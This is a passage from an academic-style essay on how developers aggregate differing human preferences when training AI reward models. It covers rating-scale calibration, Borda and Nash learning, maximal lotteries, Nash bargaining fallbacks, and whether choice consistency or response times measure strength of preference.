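| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 (between them) |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 (above both) |

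B gave the answer a lower number than A did but was more satisfied with it. The recoding uses only the order of each person's ratings, so it needs no assumption about linear shifts and stretches. If a person gives vignettes the same rating or puts them in the wrong order, the recoding may give a range of positions instead of a single one.

If both assumptions hold, the recoded positions allow comparisons of level between people. A developer can use them for maximin, though people in the same position count as tied even if their satisfaction differs. The assumptions don't justify adding the positions, because the distance between the vignettes is unknown and the top and bottom positions have no outer limit. Suppose that switching from Y to X moves Ana from position 1 to position 3 and Ben from 5 to 3. The two changes cancel out in the sum, but Ana may have gone from misery to comfort while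 Ben lost almost nothing.

Adding more vignettes narrows the intervals between them but does not show how wide they are. King and colleagues also offer a statistical model that estimates positions on a continuous scale, but the distances on that scale depend on an assumed normal distribution. Without that assumption, the developer has to assign values to the vignettes directly, for instance by deciding that the step between two of them counts as one unit for everyone.

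### Calibrating AI annotators

Language models now do much of the rating, and they use rating scales differently from people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had new annotators rate answers from PRISM. People who read the answers gave almost the same average score as the original participants, and people who heard them gave scores 7 points higher. AI annotators gave scores 10 points higher for text and 18 points higher for audio. If a developer averaged human and AI ratings, an answer could score higher just because more of its raters were AIs.

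AI annotators can also use less of the scale than people do. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a language model used only three of five labels across fifty judgments, while one human annotator used four and the other used all five. The researchers replaced the model with a person.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) sets the scale of AI judges with calibration items, which are answers to benchmark questions that the researchers know to be right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the judges also saw the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The researchers use this second pair of averages to define the ends of the scale, but the judges rate all other answers without seeing the correct one.

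This conflicts with response consistency, because the judges rate the calibration items under easier conditions. On a linear scale from 1.60 to 4.90, right answers that judges rate without help would average only 70% of the way up, and wrong answers 22%. The researchers stress the need to check calibration items before relying on them.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) places a model's free-text answer on a scale instead of asking the model for a number. It compares the answer's meaning with a written statement for each point on the scale, the lowest of which is "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time". This applies the same standard to every answer, but it measures the wording, and two people who write the same words may not be equally satisfied.

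### Ordered categories and averages

Even if everyone uses a scale in the same way, its steps may not be equal. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that responses in ordered categories almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. The same reasoning applies when one group rates two answers.

Suppose 100 people rate two answers as follows.

| Answer | Bad | Fair | Good | Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | Average with scores −1, 2, 3 |
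|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Y | 20 | 55 | 25 | 2.05 | 1.65 |

Both sets of scores keep the categories in order, but they rank the answers differently. X gets fewer bad ratings and Y gets more good ones, so their ranking depends on how large the step from bad to fair is compared with the step from fair to good. The ratings also do not show how satisfaction varies within each category.

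Researchers often fill these gaps by assuming that satisfaction follows a normal distribution. Bond and Lang show that the ranking is then secure only if both distributions have exactly the same variance. If u is normal with mean m and variance v, the average of e^u is

e^(m + v/2).

Suppose satisfaction, u, is normally distributed, with mean 1 and variance 1 for X, and mean 0.8 and variance 2.25 for Y. X has the higher average, but if the true scale is e^u, the averages are 4.5 for X and 6.9 for Y. Both scales predict the same ratings because the cut-points change along with the scale. Bond and Lang find that the choice of scale determines, for example, whether men have become happier relative to women.

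One reply is that some reversals are possible but implausible. Fabian et al. (2024) note that different assumptions about the steps reverse many findings but not all, citing work by Kaiser and Vendrik. In the table, X overtakes Y once the step from bad to fair is more than 1.5 times the step from fair to good, which is easy to imagine. If a reversal required a ratio of 20, most people would trust the original ranking. A developer can calculate and report this ratio for any pair of answers.

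Benjamin and colleagues reply by using a slider with 101 positions, which leaves little room for hidden variation within a category. They also find that people's answers are linear functions of one another, which makes it less likely that each person uses the scale in a different nonlinear way. But this finding cannot rule out a nonlinearity that everyone shares. If all respondents compress the top of the scale alike, their answers are still linear functions of one another, even though the step from 80 to 90 represents a larger difference in utility than the step from 40 to 50.

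If the correction for personal rating habits succeeds, ratings have the form φ(u_i), where φ is an unknown increasing function that is the same for everyone. This is ordinal level comparability, which permits maximin but not summing. The reverse holds for comparison data when people are equally consistent.

A developer who wants to add up ratings must either assume that φ is a straight line or choose its shape as a value judgment. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, the companion paper to Bond and Lang's article, allows for the second option when it says that the findings depend on beliefs about the distribution of happiness or on the social welfare function one adopts. For example, a developer who thinks rescuing people from bad answers is more urgent than improving good ones could score the three categories −1, 2 and 3 for that reason, and would then choose X.

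## The view that aggregation should not compare people's rewards

Ratings, anchors and normalisation are all ways to put people's rewards on a shared scale. A developer who thinks that no such scale exists, or that nobody can find it, can instead accept only rules that give the same result however each person's rewards are shifted and stretched. Blackorby and Bossert state a theorem that no such rule can treat people symmetrically and respect unanimous preferences if it uses only people's utilities for the options it ranks. A rule that meets both conditions must also use something else, such as other options, a fallback outcome or a random draw.

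In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) argue that aggregation should not compare people's rewards. They consider a developer who learns people's different rewards for the same task by watching what each person does. Doubling one person's rewards would not change that person's behavior, so the developer cannot learn the right scale by watching. Yet doubling them can change which policy has the highest total reward across people. Alamdari and colleagues add that economists and philosophers have long doubted that a universal scale of utility exists, and they strongly prefer rules whose results do not depend on the scale of each person's rewards.

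### Ranking policies by volume

Voting rules need only rankings. In principle, a developer could rank every deterministic policy by each person's average reward and then hold a vote, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. Alamdari and colleagues instead measure the share of all possible policies that a person likes no better than a given one:

F_i(π) = (volume of policies that give person i no more reward than π) / (volume of all policies).

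If a model can give three answers to a prompt, X, Y and Z, each policy is a list of three probabilities, or a point in a triangle. Suppose Ana values X at 1 and both Y and Z at 0. A policy that gives X half the time is better for her than any policy that gives X less often. The policies that give X less often fill 75% of the triangle, so F is 0.75. Adding a constant to her rewards or multiplying them by a positive number does not change this region. In tasks with many steps, Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state.

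These shares can replace rewards in familiar rules. Borda count picks the policy with the highest sum of F_i across people. Quantile fairness picks the policy with the highest minimum F_i, which is maximin applied to shares.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the alternatives. Their proof uses the policy at the centre of mass of the policy space. For any one person, policies with equal reward form a flat slice through that space, and by a theorem of Grünbaum's, a flat cut through the centre of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policies a person likes less than the central one all lie on one side of such a cut, so they make up at least 1/e of the space, whatever that person's rewards are.

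The central policy ignores people's preferences, so the algorithm looks for a better one. It picks a target share q, finds the reward each person needs to reach it, and checks with a linear program whether one policy can give everybody that much. It then raises or lowers q and repeats. When several policies reach the best q, Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest total reward after range normalisation. This tie-breaker therefore relies on the comparison between people that range normalisation involves.

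The shares also depend on the sizes of the gaps between a person's own rewards, because those gaps affect how the person ranks mixed policies. If Ana values X, Y and Z at 1, m and 0, her share for always giving Y is m. In the earlier example of range normalisation, m was 0.66 under the logistic curve and 0.49 under the linear one. The method therefore removes a person's unknown scale but still relies on the assumed shape of the noise.

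### When a pooled reward model follows the Borda rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that an ideal pooled reward model still follows the Borda rule when choices depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that influences a choice but that the model does not see, such as who made the choice. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers. A squared penalty on the rewards does not change the ranking, because with the penalty an answer's actual win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a multiple of its reward, and both terms rise with the reward.

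If people always pick the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda score is the average, across people, of the share of answers that each person likes less. *Policy Aggregation* uses the same formula, with policies in place of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda scores rank answers by average utility if, for every answer, people's departures from the average look like independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution. The two rankings can differ when a few people care very strongly about an answer.

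Real training data and models depart from the theorem's assumptions. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that adding such copies can change the rewards of unrelated answers. One remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so the developer must define the distance between two answers.

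A real reward model also cannot set each answer's reward separately, so it can fail to respect even unanimous preferences. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) construct a case in which two groups disagree about every pair of answers except one. The two answers in that pair are nearly identical, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. The disputed pairs determine the model's parameters, and the model ranks the agreed pair wrongly. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this can happen with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks whose parameters are bounded. For linear rewards, they show that the model respects unanimous preferences in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions evenly.

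### Nash learning as a lottery

Borda count can fail to choose an answer that a majority ranks first. Nash learning avoids this by training a policy on win rates instead of rewards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose answer people prefer. The solution is an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.

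Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this policy is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. Define the margin of y over y′ as

M(y,y′) = P(y preferred to y′) − P(y′ preferred to y).

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the answers whose expected margin against any other lottery is at least zero. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, it gets probability 1. Otherwise the lottery mixes answers. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by a margin of 0.30, B beats C by 0.50, and C beats A by 0.20. The maximal lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, whereas Borda count would always give B. The lottery's expected margin against always giving A is 0.3 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0, and it is also zero against always giving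 B or always giving C.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated choices between colours. Two fifths of the simulated people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and three fifths ranked blue first, then red, then green. After standard training, the model almost always answered red, while after a form of Nash learning it almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. Without green among the options, both methods led to blue. When preferences formed an even cycle, the model trained with Nash learning gave each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained the standard way settled on one colour arbitrarily.

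Nash learning does not use the fitted size of anyone's reward, but the win rates it uses still depend on how consistently people choose. In the earlier example of three people, X gets 50.7% of the labels once the first person has β = 4. Nash learning then always outputs X, as a pooled reward model would, although two of the three people prefer Y.

### Reward models that vote

A developer can remove the effect of consistency by fitting a reward model to each person and combining the models' rankings with a voting rule. In that example, Y would win by two votes to one at any positive β. In Freedman's system, mentioned earlier, the language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers can add jurors as public values change, without retraining the reward components that all jurors share.

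Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to the next choice on each ballot. Adding a near-copy of an answer therefore does not split that answer's support.

The test used simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and Freedman set their weights on six moral concerns, such as care and authority, by hand. The fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true rewards. In this small simulation, the choice of voting rule mattered most when jurors disagreed most. When all 30 jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On the other two, gender equality and marriage, instant runoff and a simple count of first places elected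 one answer, while Borda count and a count of pairwise majority wins elected another.

### Multiplying gains over a fallback

A ballot discards the sizes of the gaps between a person's rewards. A product of rewards can use them without a common unit. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, discuss such a rule as an alternative to their own, which combines people's rewards as

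(1/α) · log(average over i of exp(α·r_i)).

This formula approaches maximin as α becomes very negative. Adding the same number to everyone's rewards does not change the choice, but adding b_i to only person i's rewards multiplies that person's term by exp(α·b_i), so the rule still requires comparing reward levels across people.

Park and colleagues describe the approach of *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which allows rescaling but not shifts, and note that it also covers a version due to the mathematician John Nash that handles both. Nash's bargaining solution maximises

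Π_i [J_i(π) − d_i],

where J_i(π) is person i's average reward and d_i is their reward from a fallback outcome. If the developer replaces r_i with a_i·r_i + b_i, the same change applies to d_i. The shift b_i then cancels in the subtraction, and a_i multiplies the product for every policy alike, so the ranking stays the same. If the developer instead keeps d_i at a fixed number, such as zero, a shift can change the result.

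The result now depends largely on the fallback. In the discussion of anchors, group G values X and Y at 3 and 1, and group H values them at 0 and 1. The product is highest when the chance of X is halfway between the lowest chance at which G does as well as under the fallback and the highest chance at which H does.

| Fallback | Value to G | Value to H | Chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst answer | 1 | 0 | 50% |
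| A refusal that G minds less | 2 | 0 | 75% |
| A refusal that H minds less | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| A reference policy that gives X 90% of the time | 2.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Each group's worst answer, once the model can also give W | −1 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, W is an answer worth −1 to G and 0 to H. The model never gives W, but its availability makes every other answer look like a large gain for G, and the model no longer gives X. Park and colleagues describe using each person's minimum reward as this kind of fallback.

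In real bargaining, a party that loses little if talks fail can hold out for more. Annotators are not negotiating and cannot walk away, so the developer sets each annotator's bargaining power by choosing the fallback outcome.

### Which of Arrow's conditions each method gives up

Each method escapes Arrow's theorem, and Sen's extension of it to separately rescaled utilities, by giving up one of the conditions.

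| Method | Condition given up | How |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model (Borda) | Independence | An answer's win rate depends on its rivals |
| Volume-based Borda and quantile fairness | Independence | A policy's share depends on all possible policies |
| Jury with instant runoff | Independence | Eliminated answers affect which of the others survive |
| Nash product | Independence | The ranking of two policies depends on the fallback |
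| Nash learning | A consistent ranking for all preferences | Majorities can form a cycle, and the method returns a lottery |
| Randomly drawn annotator | Non-dictatorship, within each draw | One person's preferences settle each question |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies Arrow's main requirements when the outcome can be random. Independence is then a weaker requirement than in Arrow's theorem. Removing an answer that has no chance of being chosen changes nothing, but removing C from the three-way cycle raises A's probability from 50% to 100% and lowers B's from 20% to zero, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

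### The comparisons that remain

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 users each gain 0.1 when the chatbot leaves the grants out, and 20 users each gain 5 when it mentions them. Mentioning the grants gives the higher total gain, 100 compared with 8. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, a pooled reward model, Nash learning and a jury vote would all result in the chatbot leaving the grants out.

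A defender of these rules can reply that saying the 20 have more at stake already compares people, and that people's choices cannot support this comparison because the same choices would fit a case in which the 80 cared more. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The defender is right about choices, but we know the grants matter more to the 20 because we know what it means to be unable to afford college. A rule that forbids all comparisons between people also forbids this one, though few people would dispute it.

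*Policy Aggregation* allows a better reply because it has people rank whole policies. A student who cares far more about grants than about essay advice will rank policies mainly by how they handle grants. These rankings preserve the relative strength of each person's own preferences, which separate votes on each prompt discard.

Refusing to compare scales also leaves many rules to choose from. Shifting or rescaling any one person's rewards doesn't change the result under any of the rules below, but the rules treat the 100 students very differently.

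| Rule | Chance of mentioning the grants |
|---|---|
| Borda count, Nash learning or a jury vote | 0% |
| Randomly drawn annotator | 20% |
| Nash product, with each person's worst answer as the fallback | 20% |
| Quantile fairness | 50% |

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that under both pooled training and Nash learning, a bare majority can determine the whole policy, and a tiny shift in opinion can reverse it. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first, as it would if an annotator were drawn at random and their favourite answer used. Anonymous pairwise comparisons do not reveal these shares. If half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody ranks B first. Every pair also splits evenly if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, but then nobody ranks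 A first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are possible given the data and build a policy from those.

Quantile fairness does not depend on how many people hold each view. A single dissenter among the 100 would also get their way half the time, because only the lowest share matters. Each rule defines equality differently. A jury gives everyone one vote, quantile fairness treats equal shares of the policy space as equally good for everyone, and the Nash product lets a 1% rise in one person's gain offset a 1% fall in another's. These rules also compare people, though not by how much their welfare changes. Defenders can accept this and still prefer a principle the public can debate to weights derived from choice noise.

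Equal shares are also only as meaningful as the measure of volume used to define them. If Ana prefers X, Ben prefers Y, and the model can give only these two answers, quantile fairness gives each half the time. If two wordings of Y count as separate answers, the policy space changes from a line to a triangle. Policies that rarely give X now fill more of the space, so a policy can rank above a given share of them for Ana while giving X less often, and the chance of X falls to 29%. With ten wordings of Y it falls to 7%. Exact copies of an answer don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. A developer can merge the wordings first, but then has to decide which differences between answers count, and people who care about tone will decide differently from people who care only about content.

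## Does consistency measure strength of preference?

A fitted reward gap is a person's consistency multiplied by the gap in their utilities. Someone who treats choice noise as a common unit reads a large fitted gap as a strong preference. A critic would object that a careful reader who barely cares which answer wins would produce the same gap. The dispute does not matter to a strict follower of Edgeworth, but anyone who adds rewards hoping the total reflects how much people care needs to know what makes choices consistent.

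### Rival explanations

| Explanation of high consistency | What else should then be true |
|---|---|
| Strong preferences | The person gives up more to get the preferred answer, and is less consistent on topics that matter less to them |
| Attention | Consistency falls as the person tires, on trivial and important questions alike |
| Expertise or education | Consistency is higher in the person's own field, or among people with more schooling, even when little is at stake |
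| Fluency | A bilingual person is more consistent in their stronger language |
| Familiarity with the task | Consistency rises with practice while the stakes stay the same |
| A rule of thumb | Choices are fast and repeatable until both answers tie on the feature that the rule uses |
| Caution | Choices are slow as well as consistent |

Some of these predictions overlap. Strong preferences and rules of thumb both lead to fast, reliable choices, so speed cannot tell them apart.

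### Consistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Less consistent annotators tended to give lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points higher, on average, than the other half. Giving more weight to consistent annotators would therefore move the average towards a stricter view of harm.

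This measure of inconsistency compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, rather than answers to repeated questions. The researchers sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of those ratings and divided it by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 0 means that the annotator rated prompts within the theme almost alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the ratings varied about as much within the theme as in a random draw.

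Someone with a high ratio may still be perfectly reliable. Suppose Ana rates by theme and gives every violent prompt 100 and every privacy prompt 60. Ben rates by detail, and within each theme he gives half the prompts 100 and the other half 20. With equal numbers of prompts in the two themes, Ana's ratio is 0 and Ben's is about 1, although both might repeat every rating exactly if asked again. Ana's average rating is also higher, 80 compared with Ben's 60. A simple rule like Ana's can therefore produce both a low ratio and a high harm rating.

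Carelessness could also explain why inconsistent annotators give more permissive ratings, a pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. On a scale with fixed ends, random answers pull a person's average towards the middle. An annotator whose considered ratings average 80, but who answers a third of the prompts at random, will average about 70. So if people consider most prompts fairly harmful, careless annotators will look permissive. In response to the general concern about inattention, Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

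The correlation could therefore reflect strong feelings about harm, rules of thumb or carelessness. But it shows that a weight based on this kind of consistency would favor some people's views over others.

The same study gives some evidence against education as an explanation. Each step up the education scale changed the inconsistency ratio by 0.008, with a standard error of 0.009. Age, income and politics predicted it no better. The analysis did not include language fluency or knowledge of the subject. Of the variance that these traits left unexplained, about half was associated with the theme and 11% with the annotator. This poses a difficulty for any method that gives each person a single β, although some themes may contain more varied prompts.

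Ghafouri and colleagues also compared ratings of prompts that make the same request in different words. The table shows how often the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Request | Average ratings of the two versions | Large differences |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48 and 49 | 22% |
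| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

Ratings for the reactor prompts were no steadier than those for a question about bankers' degrees, although they should have been if consistency followed how much people care. People were steadiest where the judgment was easy. Strength of preference better explains other cases, such as the PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, presumably because there was nothing in it to care about. So low stakes can make people inconsistent, but people can also be inconsistent when the stakes are high. These are ratings of single items, so they are only indirect evidence about choices between two answers.

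### Changing consistency while the stakes stay the same

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments in which participants compared two paths of a delivery van on a grid. Everyone first learned the same scoring system, in which the van loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers then tried to get participants to choose by one of two rules. Under the current-score rule, the better path is the one with more points so far. Under the final-score rule, it is the one from which the van can still reach the highest total.

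Some participants were trained in a rule, and others only saw a different question. The question for the current-score rule was which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule.

| Intervention | Rule | Control group | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Current score | 53.7% | 75.5% |
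| Training | Final score | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Current score | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Final score | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Current score | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded question | Final score | 69.9% | 68.7% |

As a rough guide, if every pair of paths had the same reward gap, the rise from 53.7% to 75.5% would multiply the fitted gap by 7.6, and the rise from 54.8% to 65.2% would multiply it by 3.3. The scoring system was the same for everyone, so a developer would be wrong to read these increases as stronger preferences.

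The control groups made choices that matched the final-score rule about 70% of the time, so they may have been reliably applying a different standard rather than choosing at random. The β in a fitted model measures how closely choices follow the standard the model assumes, so a person who uses another standard looks noisy. Conversely, Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every test of consistency.

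Participants' opinions of the rules give another reason to doubt that consistency measures strength of preference. After training and moving to a new task, people in the current-score group agreed with their rule less (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than people in the final-score group (6.6). Yet the current-score group followed its rule more closely, and its members thought they were better at working out the score. Here consistency was related to how easy a rule was to apply rather than how much people agreed with it.

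These experiments had only nine or ten people per condition, except the one in which participants saw the relevant scores while choosing. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treated each choice as a separate observation, although a single person made up to 50 choices. The large effects of training are more convincing than the effect of rewording.

Effort and difficulty also affect how far people agree with one another, and that agreement sets the reward function's unit when a developer fits one function per group. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier project in which researchers compared summaries. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Some may have given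 way to colleagues, but the discussion is unlikely to have made them care more about summaries.

### What response times add

Since Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proposed using response times, work on reward learning with them has mostly relied on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person comparing y with y′ gathers evidence that drifts towards the better answer at a speed v, the difference in utility, with random jitter along the way. The person chooses y when the evidence reaches a boundary b, and y′ when it reaches −b. A cautious person has a distant boundary. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two results that follow from the model:

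chance of choosing y = σ(2bv), and average decision time = b · tanh(bv)/v.

The formula for the choice is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b, so in this model a person's consistency, β, is twice their caution, b. The formula for the time can be used to distinguish caution from strength of preference.

| Person | Utility difference v | Boundary b | Chance of choosing y | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
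| Ana | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

A developer who looked only at their choices would give Ben and Carla the same reward gap of 2 points. Their decision times suggest that Ben has the stronger preference and that Carla waits for more evidence before deciding.

Whether response times correct for caution depends on how a developer uses them. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives v/b, if a choice of y counts as 1 and a choice of y′ as −1. Sawarni and colleagues build their method on this ratio, with b set to 1. They assume that everyone shares one reward function, and show that when b is unknown the method learns the reward divided by b. If a developer instead fitted such rewards separately for each person and added them, Ben would get 1 and Carla 0.25. Carla's caution makes choices alone overstate her preference and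 makes the ratio understate it. Multiplying v/b by bv, which can be estimated from the choices, cancels b and leaves v².

Decision times are most useful when someone almost always picks the same answer. At b = 1, doubling v from 3 to 6 raises the chance of choosing y from 99.8% to 99.999%, which is too small a change to detect with any realistic number of choices, but it also halves the average decision time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that decision times add information about strength when preferences are strong. Decision times could therefore replace the arbitrary penalty that sets the fitted gap for someone who always picks the same answer.

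Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate the average utility difference in a population from one anonymous choice per person. They weight each choice for or against option y according to how long it took, giving very slow choices almost no weight. They prove that the average of these weighted choices approaches the true average utility difference as data accumulate. The resulting policy then has a perfect distortion of 1, which no method can guarantee from one choice per person without response times.

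The proof assumes that all annotators share the same boundary, which Echenique and colleagues call "tantamount to assuming a common temperature", meaning the same β. The method learns this boundary from the fastest responses. If some annotators are more cautious than others, the estimate will reflect the least cautious, and everyone else's slow, deliberate choices will look like weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues present response times as the source of the comparability between people that d'Aspremont and Gevers showed a sum requires, but much of that comparability comes from the assumed common boundary.

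Their test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The researchers calculated the target by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant and averaging the results, so the target was already in units of each person's choice noise. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match to this target, the estimated average preferences scored about 0.998 with response times and 0.994 without them. These close matches are not evidence that the units are equal across people.

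Tests on language data have been less encouraging. *ResponseRank* tests several signals of preference strength on data from MultiPref's 227 crowdworkers. Response times did not help. Using annotators' statements that a preference was slight or clear raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using the level of agreement among a pair's four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, but agreement is a poor sign of how much anyone cares, since four people can all mildly prefer the same answer.

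Response times probably failed partly because MultiPref's annotators also had to give categories and justifications, which took time. Sawarni and colleagues, who tested their method on images, note that with text, the delay before a decision starts may depend on what the person has to read. *ResponseRank* compares times and stated strengths only within one annotator's answers, because people differ in their usual speed. This is sensible for learning one person's preferences, but it doesn't address how to compare strength of preference between people.

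### Why evidence within one person is not enough

Suppose we could confirm that Ana's consistency follows the strength of her preferences. Her fitted rewards put A one point above B, and B three points above C. If these rewards capture relative strength correctly, she should be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C. If she is indifferent only when the chance of A is 90%, the step from C to B is nine times the step from B to A, and the ratio of three inferred from her choice noise is wrong.

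Suppose Ana and Ben both pass this test for every set of three answers. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten and dividing her β by ten would not change her choices or her answers about lotteries. Each person's rewards would be accurate on that person's own scale, but we still would not know how many of Ben's points equal one of Ana's.

Response times don't separate strength of preference from noise either. The drift-diffusion model sets the jitter in everyone's evidence to 1. Multiplying a person's utility differences, boundary and jitter by the same number leaves their choices and times unchanged, so v is the utility difference in units of that person's jitter. Someone who makes the same choices four times as fast also gets a v twice as large, whether they care more or just think and read faster. A developer who added these estimates across people would give extra weight to quick thinkers.

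Willingness to pay or wait for an answer measures how much a person values it relative to money or time. Comparing two people this way assumes that a pound or a minute is worth the same to both. Agreement between several measures would still be some evidence of stronger preference. If the people who chose most consistently also paid more, waited longer and complained more loudly when they got the other answer, most of us would conclude that they cared more. That conclusion would rest partly on the belief that people are broadly alike, which is reasonable but does not come from the preference data.

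### A study that would separate the explanations

A study could attach small bonuses to answers. Participants would choose between two answers to questions of their own, knowing that they would receive only the one they picked. The same pairs would return weeks later in a different order, sometimes with a bonus for taking one of the answers. If a bonus of m comes with y′, the chance that person i picks y is

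σ(β_i · [gap in utility − k_i·m]),

where k_i is the value of a penny to that person. The bonus that makes y and y′ equally likely is the utility gap divided by k_i, and β_i cancels. Suppose Ana and Ben both pick y 88% of the time without a bonus, but Ana switches half the time for 20 pence and Ben only for 80. Their fitted rewards are the same, yet Ben gives up four times as much money for the answer he prefers.

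The researchers would also randomly vary the conditions. Bilingual participants would judge half the pairs in each language. Some participants would get practice or instructions to take their time, and some pairs would have answers of equal length. Participants would do their reading on a separate page, so the decision time would not include reading time.

| Comparison | Fitted gap | Bonus needed to switch |
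|---|---|---|
| Important questions against idle ones, if consistency measures strength | Larger | Larger in the same proportion |
| Stronger language against weaker one, if fluency matters | Larger | Unchanged |
| After practice against before, if familiarity matters | Larger | Unchanged |
| Instructions to take more time, if caution matters | Larger, with slower choices | Unchanged |
| Late in a session against early, if attention matters | Smaller | Unchanged |
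| Answers of equal length, for someone who chooses by length | Near zero | Near zero |

If consistency measured only strength of preference, changing the language, practice or instructions would not change the fitted gap. Researchers could test for an effect of expertise by comparing specialists with other people on questions where both groups need the same bonus to switch.

Even a hundred choices per person would leave the fitted gaps too imprecise to sort individuals reliably. With 200 bilingual participants making 50 choices in each language, the average difference between languages would have a standard error of about 0.03 if the effect were the same size for everyone.

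Hess and Rose's objection to separating consistency from taste still applies to this design, because β_i and k_i affect choices only through their product. Ben may demand 80 pence because he is rich, so the researchers could repeat the test with waiting time in place of money. If Ben also accepts four times as long a wait as Ana, his wealth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

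## Do reference points mean the same to different people?

People's choices don't determine the zero points of their learned reward functions, so a developer who applies maximin to those rewards has to choose an anchor, a reference point at which to set everyone's reward level equal. Relying on an anchor can involve two separate claims. The first is that people understand the anchor in the same way, so that "acceptable" sets the same standard for all of them. The second is that people are equally well off at the anchor. Researchers can test much of the first claim, but the second can be false even when the first is true.

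Suppose we could measure welfare on a common scale from 0 to 10, and the reference policy leaves group G at 8 and group H at 2. Measured from the reference policy, both groups have a gain of zero. A new model would put G at 7 and H at 5, for gains of −1 and 3. Maximin applied to gains keeps the reference policy, because its lowest gain is 0. Maximin applied to welfare picks the new model, because it raises the lowest level from 2 to 5. The results differ because the same reference policy serves G better than H, not because either group misunderstands it.

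### Tests of the vignette assumptions

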